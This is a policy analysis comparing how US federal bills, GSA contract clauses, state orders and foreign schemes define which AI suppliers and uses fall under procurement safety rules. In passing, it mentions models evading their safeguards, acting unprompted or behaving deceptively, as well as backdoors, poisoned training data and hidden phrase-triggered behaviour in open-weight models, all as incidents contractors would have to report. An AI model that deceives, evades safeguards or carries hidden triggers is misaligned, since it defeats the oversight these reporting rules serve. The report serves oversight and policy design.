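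Drafters could solve this by dividing the duties. Terms on storage, access and deletion would bind any company that handles the data. Terms on testing, known weaknesses and notice of model changes would bind the company that controls training. GSA's June roles took roughly this approach, and the main objection to them was practical, since the developer still had to agree. GSA's retreat makes sense for a clause about safeguarding data, but someone drafting a broader safety standard would have less reason to copy it.

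### Fully open and open-weight models

The flow-down rules are hardest to apply to models that anyone can download. A reseller that uses one may have no contact or contract with the developer. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the June flow-down obligations unworkable for open-weight developers. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to exclude open-source and open-weight model developers that don't host a service.

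The March draft banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities, and Jenner & Block noted that the ban would cover open-source components of foreign origin. In June, GSA allowed incidental foreign components if they introduced no security risk or foreign control. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the potential exclusion of open-source AI.

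The final clause contains a narrow exception. A prime contractor doesn't have to pass down the terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control for a "Fully Open Model", whose developer has published the architecture, weights, code and data. The exception also covers an "Open-LLM Component", a category for other open-source parts, but not an open-weight model.

A plausible reason for the distinction is that outsiders can check more of a fully open model. If the training data and code are public, researchers can look for material that a foreign government might have inserted, and could repeat the training. With the weights alone, they can run and test the model, but a hidden behavior triggered only by a rare phrase would be very difficult to find. Publishing the data and code doesn't mean that anyone has examined them, however, and few organizations could afford to retrain a large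 model.

The exception is narrower than its name might suggest. An American company that hosts a fully open model for an agency still receives the agency's prompts and must follow the data protection terms. The prime contractor must also maximize the use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States. If the model were open-weight rather than fully open, the foreign-control terms would apply to the host as well. The flow-down rule would impose no terms on the foreign developer that published the weights if it had no subcontract and saw no data.

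Open models do make one duty easier to perform, which is notifying the agency when the model changes. The developer can't alter a copy on the host's servers, so the host makes every change itself and can report it without relying on the developer. But if the developer later discovers a serious flaw, it may have no list of users to warn. A safety standard might therefore make the host responsible for monitoring the developer's public announcements, as companies already do for security flaws in open-source software.

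### Section 889 and the contractor's other business

The flow-down clauses extend duties back through the product's supply chain. Congress used a different method for Chinese telecommunications equipment in Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The section covers equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and certain surveillance and radio equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera.

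Part A, which took effect in August 2019, bars agencies from buying any product or service that uses the covered equipment as a substantial or essential component. An agency therefore may not buy internet service that runs through a Huawei router, even from an American company.

Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses the covered equipment in this way. Under the federal purchasing rules, the ban applies even if the use is unrelated to government work. Suppose a manufacturer sells desks to an agency and uses a Huawei router to run the network in a factory that makes only garden furniture. The desks contain no telecommunications equipment, so the sale complies with Part A, but Part B still bars the contract unless an exception or waiver applies.

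The prime contractor has to pass Part A down to its subcontractors, but not Part B. The officials who wrote the rule interpreted the law's reference to a company that an agency contracts with to mean only the prime contractor. Part B therefore applies only to the prime contractor, though it covers everything that company does. The GSA clause can apply to several suppliers, but only for work on one product.

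When the government put Part B into effect with an interim rule in July 2020, it estimated that compliance would cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year and more than $2 billion in each later year. Much of the work was finding out what equipment a company had. The estimate was this high even though the rule required only a "reasonable inquiry" into information the company already possessed, and no audit.

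Congress also let the head of an agency grant a one-time waiver lasting until August 2022 at the latest. To get one, a company had to explain why it needed more time, disclose where the covered equipment was in its supply chain, and submit a plan to remove it. The Director of National Intelligence could grant separate waivers in the interest of national security. In August 2020, the month Part B took effect, the Director gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver so it could keep buying low-risk goods from suppliers that weren't ready.

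### What an AI version would look like

An AI safety rule modeled on Part A might bar agencies from buying any product that contains a frontier model unless the model's developer has filed a safety report with a federal office and agreed to tell that office about serious changes. The rule would apply whether the agency bought the product from the developer or from a reseller.

This would avoid most of the failures in the notice example. The reseller would check a public list for the model instead of having to persuade the developer to sign anything, and the developer would send its notices straight to the government. A developer that wanted its model in federal products would have a reason to file even if it never dealt with an agency itself. One that didn't care about federal sales could ignore the rule, and agencies would lose access to its models. Someone would also have to keep the list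 accurate, which is harder than it was for telecommunications equipment. Congress named five companies in Section 889, but a list of acceptable models would need updating with every release.

A rule modeled on Part B would go much further. Agencies could not contract with any company that used an unlisted frontier model anywhere in its business. The desk manufacturer would lose its contract if its marketing staff wrote advertisements with a chatbot that ran on an unlisted model. It would have to check its accounting software, its customer service tools and whatever its employees had signed up for on their own. It could also fall out of compliance without doing anything, because a software vendor can switch models overnight without telling its customers, whereas a router generally stays the same until someone replaces it.

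A rule covering every frontier model a contractor uses would put a burden on most contractors out of proportion to its benefit, since a desk manufacturer's choice of chatbot has very little effect on how developers build frontier models. The case for such a rule is stronger for the developers themselves. A developer may run its most capable model internally for months before selling it, and a flow-down clause attached to a product can't cover a model that isn't in any product. Under the broader rule, a contract for an older chatbot would bring the unreleased model into scope.

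Drafters could therefore combine a Part A rule for every product containing a frontier model with a Part B rule for frontier developers only. They would still have to decide how to treat a contractor that builds its products on another company's model. S. 5601 has a separate test for that case.

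## How do defence bills use contract size to define covered AI companies?

S. 5601, the Senate bill with the $100 million contract threshold, could cover AI developers and contractors that build on another company's model. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) introduced it on September 29, 2026, as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act.

An insider threat comes from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who copies a model's weights for a foreign government. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* describes a letter that Banks sent to the Pentagon and OMB in October. He warned that an insider at an AI company could steal a model, reveal how the military uses it, or plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness an attacker can exploit later. His example was a former Google engineer convicted in January of economic espionage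 involving the company's AI technology. He did not cite a new case at any of the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

### The two tests

The Vanguard USA (2026) describes two tests, and a company must meet both. Under the contract test, the company must have entered, or be seeking to enter, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for an AI system or for services that use one.

A company meets the research test if it and its affiliates, such as a parent or subsidiary, together spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract. It also meets the test if it uses a model that a company with that level of spending developed or controls.

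As a formula:

covered = (V ≥ $100 million) and (R ≥ $1 billion or M ≥ $1 billion)

V is the total value of the Pentagon AI contracts that the company holds or seeks. R is the company's three-year spending on AI research, including its affiliates' spending. M is the same spending figure for the developer of any outside model the company uses. If it uses models from several developers, M is the highest of their figures, and if it uses no outside model, M is zero.

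A company with $8 billion in research spending but only $40 million in Pentagon contracts is not covered, because of the "and". Another company with $150 million in contracts that builds on the first company's model is covered because of the "or", even if it spends nothing on research.

The research test probably excludes fewer companies than one would expect from the $1 billion figure. A contractor building a large AI product for the Pentagon has good reason to use a model from one of the biggest developers, and using one is enough to meet the test. The test mainly excludes contractors that train modest models themselves or get them from small developers. The $100 million figure is therefore the main reason the list is short.

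Research spending is a rough proxy for the ability to build a frontier model, and it can be measured without testing any models. But a company could meet the definition by spending $1 billion on self-driving car research without training a frontier model. It is also unclear from the definition as reported whether the computing power a developer buys for training counts as research, although this is one of the largest costs of building a frontier model.

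### What covered companies would owe

The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue regulations, and companies would have nothing to report until then. If the bill became law on the last day of 2026, the regulations would be due in late June 2027.

Vincent and The Vanguard USA together describe these duties:

- When it bids, the company reports how it vets staff, controls access, secures its supply chain and protects its models from theft and tampering. It also reports who has access to the model weights.
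- It reports known or suspected material incidents, such as espionage or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had prompted.
- At least once every 90 days, it certifies that this information is still accurate and complete.
- Within 72 hours of discovery, it reports anything that poses an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights.
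- Within seven days of learning that a problem is material, it reports a vulnerability or worrying behavior in a model.

The two accounts differ on who must meet the seven-day deadline. Vincent says it applies to the contractor. The Vanguard USA mentions only a deadline for the Secretary, who would have seven days after a 72-hour notice to inform the House and Senate Armed Services committees. Both may be right, because the notification system developed from S. 4656, which Gillibrand introduced in June and which sets one seven-day deadline for the contractor and another for the Secretary.

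The 90-day certification may be the most demanding requirement. A developer that releases a new model or reorganizes its security team mid-quarter would have to update its whole account of who can access the weights, and a false certification could be expensive.

### Five invented companies

The first company is a frontier developer that has spent $6 billion on AI research. Its Pentagon contract has a ceiling of $200 million, and the Pentagon has obligated $10 million so far. The company easily meets the research test, so its coverage depends on whether the $100 million threshold applies to the contract's ceiling or to the amount obligated.

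Counting a contract's ceiling seems the more natural reading, because the bill also covers companies that are only seeking contracts. The Pentagon hasn't obligated any money to a bidder, so the only way to value a bid is by what the contract might pay. Counting only obligated money could cover a developer while it was bidding and drop it once it won, which would be strange. The regulations would still need to settle which amount counts.

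The second company is an integrator that does no research of its own. It has a $150 million contract to build a tool that plans aircraft maintenance, using the first company's model. S. 5601 covers it because of the model it uses. The integrator can describe how it vets its own staff, but only the developer knows who has access to the weights. If the developer's own Pentagon contracts came to less than $100 million, the bill would cover the integrator but not the developer.

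The third company is a developer that has also spent $6 billion on research but sells to the Pentagon only through a reseller, which has a $300 million contract. The developer has neither entered nor sought a contract, so on an ordinary reading it isn't covered. The reseller probably is, if reselling a model counts as using it. If three unrelated resellers instead each held a $60 million contract for the same model, none of the four companies would be covered, even though the Pentagon's contracts for that model would total $180 million.

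The fourth company, a frontier developer with a $5 million contract, fails the contract test however capable its models are. If it then bid on a $95 million contract, its total would reach $100 million and it would be covered as a company seeking a contract. It might then have to tell the Pentagon who can access its weights and which incidents it has had, and still lose the competition. The reported definition gives no end date for "seeking", so it's unclear whether the losing bidder would have to keep certifying every 90 days.

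The last company has a $2 billion contract to supply drones. It trained the small model that each drone uses to navigate, and has spent $80 million on AI research over three years. Whether the company meets the contract test depends on how much of the contract price counts. If the whole drone counts as an AI system, the total is $2 billion. If only the navigation software counts, and it accounts for 3 percent of the price, the total is $60 million.

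The drone maker's own spending is far too low to meet the research test. But if its engineers built the navigation model by adapting an open-weight model from a developer that had spent billions, the company would arguably be using that developer's model and so would meet the test. It might meet the test even if its engineers only used a commercial AI assistant to write their code, because the reported wording doesn't limit "uses" to the product the Pentagon buys. That reading would exclude hardly any large contractor, so the drafters probably meant something narrower.

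It's also unclear whether a company with five contracts signed in different years would have five different three-year research periods, whether a cloud provider that owns a large minority stake in an AI developer is an affiliate, and whether contracts that ended years ago still count toward the total.

### S. 4656: designating the model

The U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 sets no dollar threshold for contractors. It defines a covered contractor as an entity that "develops or provides a frontier artificial intelligence model" to the Department of Defense under a covered contract. A covered contract can be for almost any kind of AI work, including training, fine-tuning, hosting and integration, as long as the result is for the Department's use.

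The definition of a covered contract also includes any "other agreement" for such work. This phrase could cover Other Transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 deal with Anthropic. The Vanguard USA describes S. 5601's threshold only in terms of contracts. If S. 5601 has no similar phrase, a developer could argue that a $200 million prototype agreement does not count toward the threshold.

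S. 4656 relies on the Secretary of Defense to designate frontier models instead of using contract size. The Secretary can designate a general-purpose or other large-scale model that has significant national security relevance because of its scale, capability, military use or potential for misuse. The frontier developer with the $5 million contract would be covered once the Secretary designated its model.

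Designation can respond quickly to a new model, and it can cover a harmful model even if it is cheap. But it depends on the Secretary's willingness to act. The definition sets no deadline for the first designation and doesn't require the Secretary to designate every model that qualifies, so a Secretary could spare a favored supplier by leaving its model undesignated. A dollar threshold is cruder, but it would be harder to manipulate this way once the regulations had settled how to count contract dollars.

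Besides stolen weights, the bill's contract clause would require companies to report other incidents involving any model they "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided". One such incident is a materially increased capability for cyber offense that the company hasn't already disclosed to the Pentagon. For example, a developer might discover that an unreleased model is far better at breaking into computer networks than anything it has sold. It would have seven days to tell the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon had bought only an older chatbot.

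This is closer to a general safety standard than a rule about insiders is. The same list includes deceptive behavior, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research toward more powerful AI. Contractors would have seven days to report these behaviors and material vulnerabilities, and 72 hours to report theft of weights, foreign infiltration attempts, supply chain compromises and poisoned training data. The Secretary could also require notice of other incidents, but the bill sets no specific deadline for reporting them.

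The clause would go into new contracts starting 30 days after enactment, and the Department would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. This schedule is faster than the one for S. 5601's regulations, but the clause would bind nobody until the Secretary designated a model.

For the Pentagon's own decisions, S. 4656 sets its scope by how the AI is used, regardless of the size of the seller or the model. A senior official would have to approve each "high-consequence" application before operational use, and that category includes support for lethal targeting and cyber operations with effects outside the Department's networks. If the drone maker's small model helped to choose targets, the Department would need this approval even though the company would probably have no reporting duties.

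### The Jackson amendment: a wide scope without duties

In June 2026, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed another definition in an amendment to the House version of the fiscal year 2027 defense authorization act. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers a contractor that develops, maintains or operates AI systems for the Department of Defense and has access to AI systems, models, development infrastructure or related technical information. The access condition excludes almost no contractors, because a company that operates an AI system already has access to one.

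Within 180 days, the Secretary would issue guidance on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual activity. The guidance would also identify the roles and models that need stronger protection. Within a year the Secretary would assess the risks and update the guidance, and a report to Congress would be due by July 1, 2028. But the amendment expressly provides that contractors don't have to adopt any of the recommended measures.

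A broad definition is easy to defend when the guidance using it is voluntary. A ten-person firm that maintains one image classifier for the Army can ignore the guidance. The same definition would be a poor fit for S. 5601's duties, because that firm would have to recertify its security every 90 days. But voluntary guidance can later become a requirement, as happened with FedRAMP in Tillipman's account, and compliance could then be expensive for the firms the definition covers.

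The table applies the three definitions to the invented companies.

| Company | S. 5601 | S. 4656 | Jackson amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a $200 million ceiling and $10 million obligated | Covered if ceilings count | Covered if the Secretary designates its model | Covered, no duties |
| Integrator with no research of its own | Covered | Covered if the Secretary designates the model it supplies | Covered, no duties |
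| Developer selling only through a reseller | Not covered, though the reseller probably is | Unclear, because the developer has no contract itself | Probably not covered |
| Frontier developer with a $5 million contract | Not covered | Covered if the Secretary designates its model | Covered, no duties |
| Drone maker with its own small model | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, no duties |

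None of the three clearly covers a developer that sells through a reseller, so dropping the contract threshold wouldn't fix that problem. The threshold's main drawback is that it leaves out the $5 million developer, whose weights are as attractive to a spy as those of a larger supplier. The threshold makes more sense for Banks's other two worries, because an insider at a company with very little Pentagon business has fewer military secrets to reveal and fewer military systems to sabotage.

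A separate House proposal would define its scope by the type of incident rather than the type of company. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft for the 2027 act that would have the Pentagon track AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A covered vulnerability would include an exploitable weakness that could materially affect a mission or create safety risks. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected disclosures, so an engineer at a small supplier could report a problem regardless of contract size. However, Wiley found it unclear who would be required to report anything.

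### Section 1513 of the 2026 act

These bills are proposals, but Congress has already passed one AI security requirement for Pentagon suppliers. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for "covered artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies".

The section broadly covers AI that the Department acquires, including components such as source code and model weights. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI under an agreement with the Department. It sets no minimum contract size or research budget, so it would cover the $5 million developer and the drone maker. Coverage of the developer that sells through the reseller is again doubtful, because that developer has no agreement with the Department.

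According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework must address supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data, tampering by adversaries, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It must also cover companies' day-to-day security, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting. S. 5601 would cover many of the same subjects and would mainly add regular disclosures to the Pentagon and reports on how models behave.

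Akin Gump's *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the section, which called for a "risk-based" framework, meaning one whose requirements get stricter as the danger increases. For example, a small firm hosting a model that schedules truck repairs might need ordinary access controls, while a frontier developer might need protection against a foreign intelligence service.

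S. 5601 applies all of its requirements to a company with $100 million in contracts and none to a company with $99 million, so a company just below the threshold has a reason to turn down a small order. A risk-based framework would avoid this problem, the main weakness of a fixed threshold, because its requirements could rise in steps. But someone must decide which requirements apply to each system, and that decision can be as contentious as writing a definition.

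The framework binds a company only once the Pentagon writes it into contract terms. Congress indicated that it should extend the Department's existing cybersecurity frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), as Freshfields explains. The Pentagon created CMMC in response to suppliers that claimed compliance they didn't have. A solicitation states the security level the work requires, and a company must have reached that level to win the contract. Some levels require an outside assessor, and the requirement also applies to subcontractors that handle the protected information.

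If the Pentagon used CMMC, it would not have to build a new inspection system, and many suppliers already know the process. But CMMC protects government information on contractors' computers, and a frontier developer's most valuable asset is its own model. If the model's weights are on servers that contain no government information, the usual CMMC assessment might not cover them. CMMC also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, so an ordinary chatbot subscription could fall outside an AI version that kept this exemption. The Pentagon would have to change both features for the framework to protect frontier models well.

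According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Section 1532 of the 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer, and sources tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, with case-by-case waivers. Section 1533 sets up a team to create a Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models. The Section 1532 ban is much easier to apply than a spending threshold, because a contracting officer only has to know where the product came from.

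Section 1513 has had little visible effect so far. In his October letter, Banks was still asking the Pentagon to find out from frontier developers what counterintelligence measures they had and how they controlled employees' access. He also asked for an assessment of the gaps in their programs. A working framework would have provided at least some of this information.

### The 2027 provisions

S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had already finished its own version of the 2027 defense authorization act. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* reports that the committee approved that version, S. 4784, on June 11 by 18 votes to 9. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 for a motion to limit debate on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. More attempts followed in late July.

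Banks may have secured a related provision in the committee's bill. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* mentions a measure he worked on in the defense act that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. The description gives no section number or dollar threshold, so it isn't evidence that the committee adopted S. 5601's definition.

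The Jackson amendment's status is no more certain. Representatives file amendments with the House Rules Committee, which decides which ones reach the floor and leaves out many. For example, Mondaq reports that the committee left out an amendment by Representative Chris Deluzio on stock buybacks. A filed amendment is therefore one member's proposal and doesn't show that the House agreed to it.

By mid-November Congress hadn't passed the 2027 act. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes its prospects as uncertain, mostly because of disputes over total defense spending and military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expected negotiators to settle the act and the defense spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. AI reporting rules are a small part of those negotiations, so negotiators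 could easily add or drop them for reasons unrelated to their merits.

S. 5601 could still become law as part of a final compromise. Otherwise it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Gillibrand's party is due to control both chambers by then, which might help. The sponsors could also specify in a new version whether the $100 million refers to ceilings or obligations.

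## How do US states and other countries define scope when they buy AI?

GSA's clause defines its scope by technology (it covers LLMs), and S. 5601 does so by supplier. The main alternative is to define scope by how the agency will use the system. Under a use-based rule, a chatbot might need very few checks when it corrects grammar but many when it helps decide who receives unemployment benefits.

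Michigan's experience shows the kind of harm these rules are meant to prevent. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency signed a $47 million contract for a system called MiDAS, which included fraud-detection algorithms. By 2015 MiDAS had wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The harm came from the job the state gave the software, but a rule worded like GSA's clause would not have covered MiDAS because it was not an LLM. A rule for frontier models would not have covered it either.

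### California's risk ratings

California already defined scope by use before its governor issued a new order on AI purchasing in 2026. State agencies must complete the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) when they buy, renew or build generative AI systems. They must also complete it for free products if staff put state data into them. An agency that downloads an open-weight model and uses it on state files must therefore assess it, whereas GSA's clause wouldn't cover the download.

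The form rates each system low, moderate or high on three things: how the agency will use it, what data it handles, and how much damage a security failure could do. The highest of the three becomes the overall rating:

rating = max(use, data, security impact)

For example, a system with a moderate use and a low security impact still rates high if it processes confidential data. A system that informs safety decisions, such as how much weight a bridge can bear, also rates high.

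If the rating is low, the agency can usually go ahead with the purchase. If it is moderate or high, the agency must consult the Department of Technology before awarding the contract and confirm a list of safeguards, including that people verify the system's output and that public services can continue if it fails. The February 2025 version of *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*, in California's State Administrative Manual, also requires the agency to evaluate the vendor's security and its documentation of training data. The planned use therefore determines how much the state asks about the model.

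Most of these duties fall on the agency, which makes sense because the vendor may not know what the agency does with its product. The vendor's main duty under the manual is to notify the state if it will supply generative AI, or use it in work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the performance of the contract. One of the manual's examples is using generative AI to examine nonpublic data. A technology consultant who summarizes an agency's private files with an LLM would probably have to disclose this, although GSA's final clause normally excludes such a consultant.

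The state collects these disclosures on a form for each solicitation, so a company doesn't have to list every product in its catalog. Industry Insider's *CDT, DGS to Begin Requiring Vendors to Report Generative AI* reports that officials asked resellers to work with the original manufacturers to find out which products contain generative AI.

Virginia also starts with the intended use. Under the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* from its Office of Data Governance and Analytics, an agency decides whether it should deploy AI for the job at all before it decides whether a particular vendor's system is acceptable.

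### California's 2026 order

California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on March 30, gave two departments until July 28 to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. Companies would "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards" against misuse of their technologies. The order lists illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations as subjects to cover.

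As worded, the order covers the seller's general safety practices, not only the product the state buys. Suppose a company sells a transcription tool to the state and an image generator to the public. To be certified, the company could have to explain how it prevents people from making sexual images of children with the image generator, even though no state employee uses it.

The duty would apply to the whole company, but the company would only have to explain its policies, and the order sets no minimum that those policies must meet. The departments could also recommend something narrower, because under the order the certifications only "may be incorporated" into state contracting where existing purchasing law allows. The state doesn't appear to have published the text of the certifications.

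The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) describes a plan to vet companies based partly on their answers, which suggests a company could lose a contract over a poor answer. Two law firms are more cautious about the order's effect. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls it "legally modest", and Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

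Two other parts of the order also concern the company. One calls for reforms to keep the state from contracting with entities that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties, even if the violation involved nothing the state bought. The other requires the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. A developer that loses Pentagon business in a dispute like Anthropic's could therefore still sell to California agencies.

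### The GovAI Coalition's documents

Local governments rarely have the staff to write their own AI contracts, so many share templates through the GovAI Coalition. The City of San José founded it in November 2023, and by August 2025 it included more than 850 public agencies.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a form on which a vendor states what an AI product does and why, what setting it is intended for, and how the vendor trained it. If a product has several functions, the vendor must list each one separately. Sacramento County's copy, the *AI FactSheet*, also covers how often the models change and whether a customer can stay on the current model.

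Vendors complete a FactSheet because an agency requires it or because they have joined the GovAI Coalition's registry. No general law requires it. Companies that join the registry pledge to complete and maintain a FactSheet for the AI systems they intend to sell to government agencies. The pledge doesn't cover products they sell only to private customers. The FactSheet isn't limited to LLMs or high-risk systems.

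The GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement is a template for contract terms on AI systems. It binds a vendor only when an agency puts it in a contract. The coalition invites agencies to edit its templates, so two cities could apply different versions to the same product.

The FactSheet's breadth is useful only if vendors answer it well. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the FactSheet in *Disclosure or Marketing?* because there was little evidence of how vendors and agencies use such documents. *New research* (TechBetter), a summary by one of the researchers, recommends treating these disclosures as tools for building trust, not for compliance or assessing quality. A completed FactSheet can help an agency ask better questions, but it doesn't prove that a product is safe.

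### The EU's two sets of clauses

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists several sets of model terms for buying AI, including the European Union's. A community of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current EU clauses in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary. They cover only matters specific to AI, so a public buyer attaches them to a contract that sets the price and other ordinary terms.

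The clauses come in two versions. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, and it follows the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The light version is for other AI systems, where the Act doesn't impose these requirements but a buyer may still want some of them in the contract.

The choice of version depends mostly on the system's intended purpose. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits. Some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people.

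The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider specifies, for example in the instructions or sales materials. A seller can therefore affect the classification by describing its product as a writing assistant. The Act partly addresses this problem, because an agency that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk can take on the provider's legal duties. The agency would then need technical information that only the supplier has, so it has a strong reason to negotiate the full version of the clauses before it makes the change.

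### Canada's supplier list and directive

Canada has separate rules for AI suppliers and for how AI is used. To join the federal government's list of prequalified AI suppliers, companies had to show competence in AI ethics as well as in technical work. The list has three bands, for contracts worth up to 1 million, 4 million and 9 million Canadian dollars. Listed companies can compete for contracts more easily, but being listed is little evidence that a particular use of AI is safe.

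Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines its scope by how a system is used. It applies when a federal department uses technology to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. These are decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they receive a pension.

Before the department puts the system into service, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. The requirements increase with the level, and at the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

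The directive's definition includes older technology. A federal system like MiDAS would be in scope because it would help decide whether people had committed fraud. California's risk assessment would not cover such a system if it contained no generative AI, because the state checks the technology before it considers the use.

### One model, two uses

Suppose a benefits agency buys a general-purpose chatbot to draft template letters that contain no personal details. A year later, staff start pasting in benefit claims and asking the chatbot which applicants qualify. An official approves each decision. The model, supplier and price have not changed.

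| Scheme | Drafting template letters | Assessing benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| California's risk assessment | Low, if the data is public | High, because the claims contain personal data |
| Certification under California's 2026 order | The seller explains its policies, if the state adopts the certification | No change |
| GovAI FactSheet | The vendor completes it if the agency requires it | Same form, but the answers on purpose may be out of date |
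| EU model clauses | Light version, if the buyer wants it | Full version, unless the exception applies |
| Canada's supplier list | Affects which suppliers can compete | No change |
| Canada's directive | Not covered | Covered, at a level that depends on the impact |

The chatbot's new use changes how California's risk assessment, the EU clauses and Canada's directive apply to it. The others depend on the seller or the product. GSA's clause does too, so it would cover the chatbot in the same way for both jobs.

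California's result depends heavily on the data. For simple office tasks, agencies can use a shorter form, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), which covers email templates but allows only public information. A letter containing a claimant's name and address would need the full assessment. The form lists eligibility assessments for income assistance as an example of moderate risk, so the claims system might rate only moderate if the agency removed everything that identified the applicants. That seems too low, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses the same money either way.

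Use-based rules also rely on the agency to notice when its use has changed. California requires a new form when an agency enables more AI features, but here the staff are using the same chat box with no new features. The shorter form requires the full assessment for any group that uses the product with personal data, and that requirement would cover the claims. An agency could more easily miss a change that involved neither new features nor personal data. The full assessment includes a question about how the agency will check whether the risk level has changed, but agencies answer it only for moderate and high ratings.

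### Harm to citizens and general capabilities

Defining scope by use works well for addressing harm to the people an agency serves. Suppose a chatbot misreads 2 percent of documents. If it drafts letters, an employee can correct the mistakes before the letters are sent. If it assesses 50,000 claims, it will misread about 1,000 of them, and some applicants could lose income they need if an official doesn't notice. Human review and a way to appeal would reduce that harm, however capable the model is.

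An agency's use of a model is a poor way to judge risks that come from the model's general capabilities. California would rate the purchase low if the agency bought the model to draft letters, even if the model can find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The rating would rise to high if the agency started using it for benefit claims, but the extra safeguards would protect the state's data and the claimants. They wouldn't stop a criminal with a separate subscription from misusing the model or make the developer's weights harder to steal.

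California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) cites AI agents that hacked companies and apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons. It calls for recommendations on changing state law, including whether to require "all large frontier developers" to have independent verifiers in their labs. That requirement would apply even to developers that had never sold anything to the state. The EU's AI Act also has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which apply whether a customer uses the model for letters or for benefit claims.

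## Does the amount a government buys track which AI systems matter?

A dollar threshold such as the $100 million in S. 5601 makes sense only if the government spends the most on the AI systems that most need safety rules. The threshold could miss one of the most capable models in the world because an agency pays almost nothing for it, or cover a contractor that has never built such a model because an agency pays it billions.

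In this comparison, a system matters if it is among the most capable general-purpose models or could severely harm people outside the agency that buys it. This definition excludes systems like Michigan's MiDAS, which caused harm through the task the state used it for. Use-based rules already address such systems.

Capability indexes combine a model's results on many tests into one score, giving a rough ranking of models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in late September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. These scores measure how well a model handles difficult tasks, which is only loosely related to how much damage it could do.

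Developers' own risk ratings are more directly about harm. On September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework and a first for its models. Other developers use different scales, so nobody can merge the ratings into one ranking. Developers also have a conflict of interest when they rate their own systems, as Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). She adds that developers have offered little evidence for their risk forecasts. Her criticism is a good reason to be wary of reassuring ratings, but an alarming one like Astra's is easier to believe because OpenAI had to restrict access to the model's cyber capabilities as a result.

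### How much does the federal government spend on AI?

There is no dependable total for federal AI spending. Fortune (2026) puts all federal technology spending at about $140 billion a year, of which AI is a fraction. Schoemaker cites $3.3 billion for AI across the whole government, but only for 2022.

Fortune (2024) found a much smaller total in public contract awards for AI and generative AI work. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, the Department of Defense awarded roughly $670 million to nearly 323 companies. The Department of Homeland Security awarded another $22 million to 20 companies in 2022 and 2023. The two counts probably rely on different definitions of AI or spending. Other agencies' purchases are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer.

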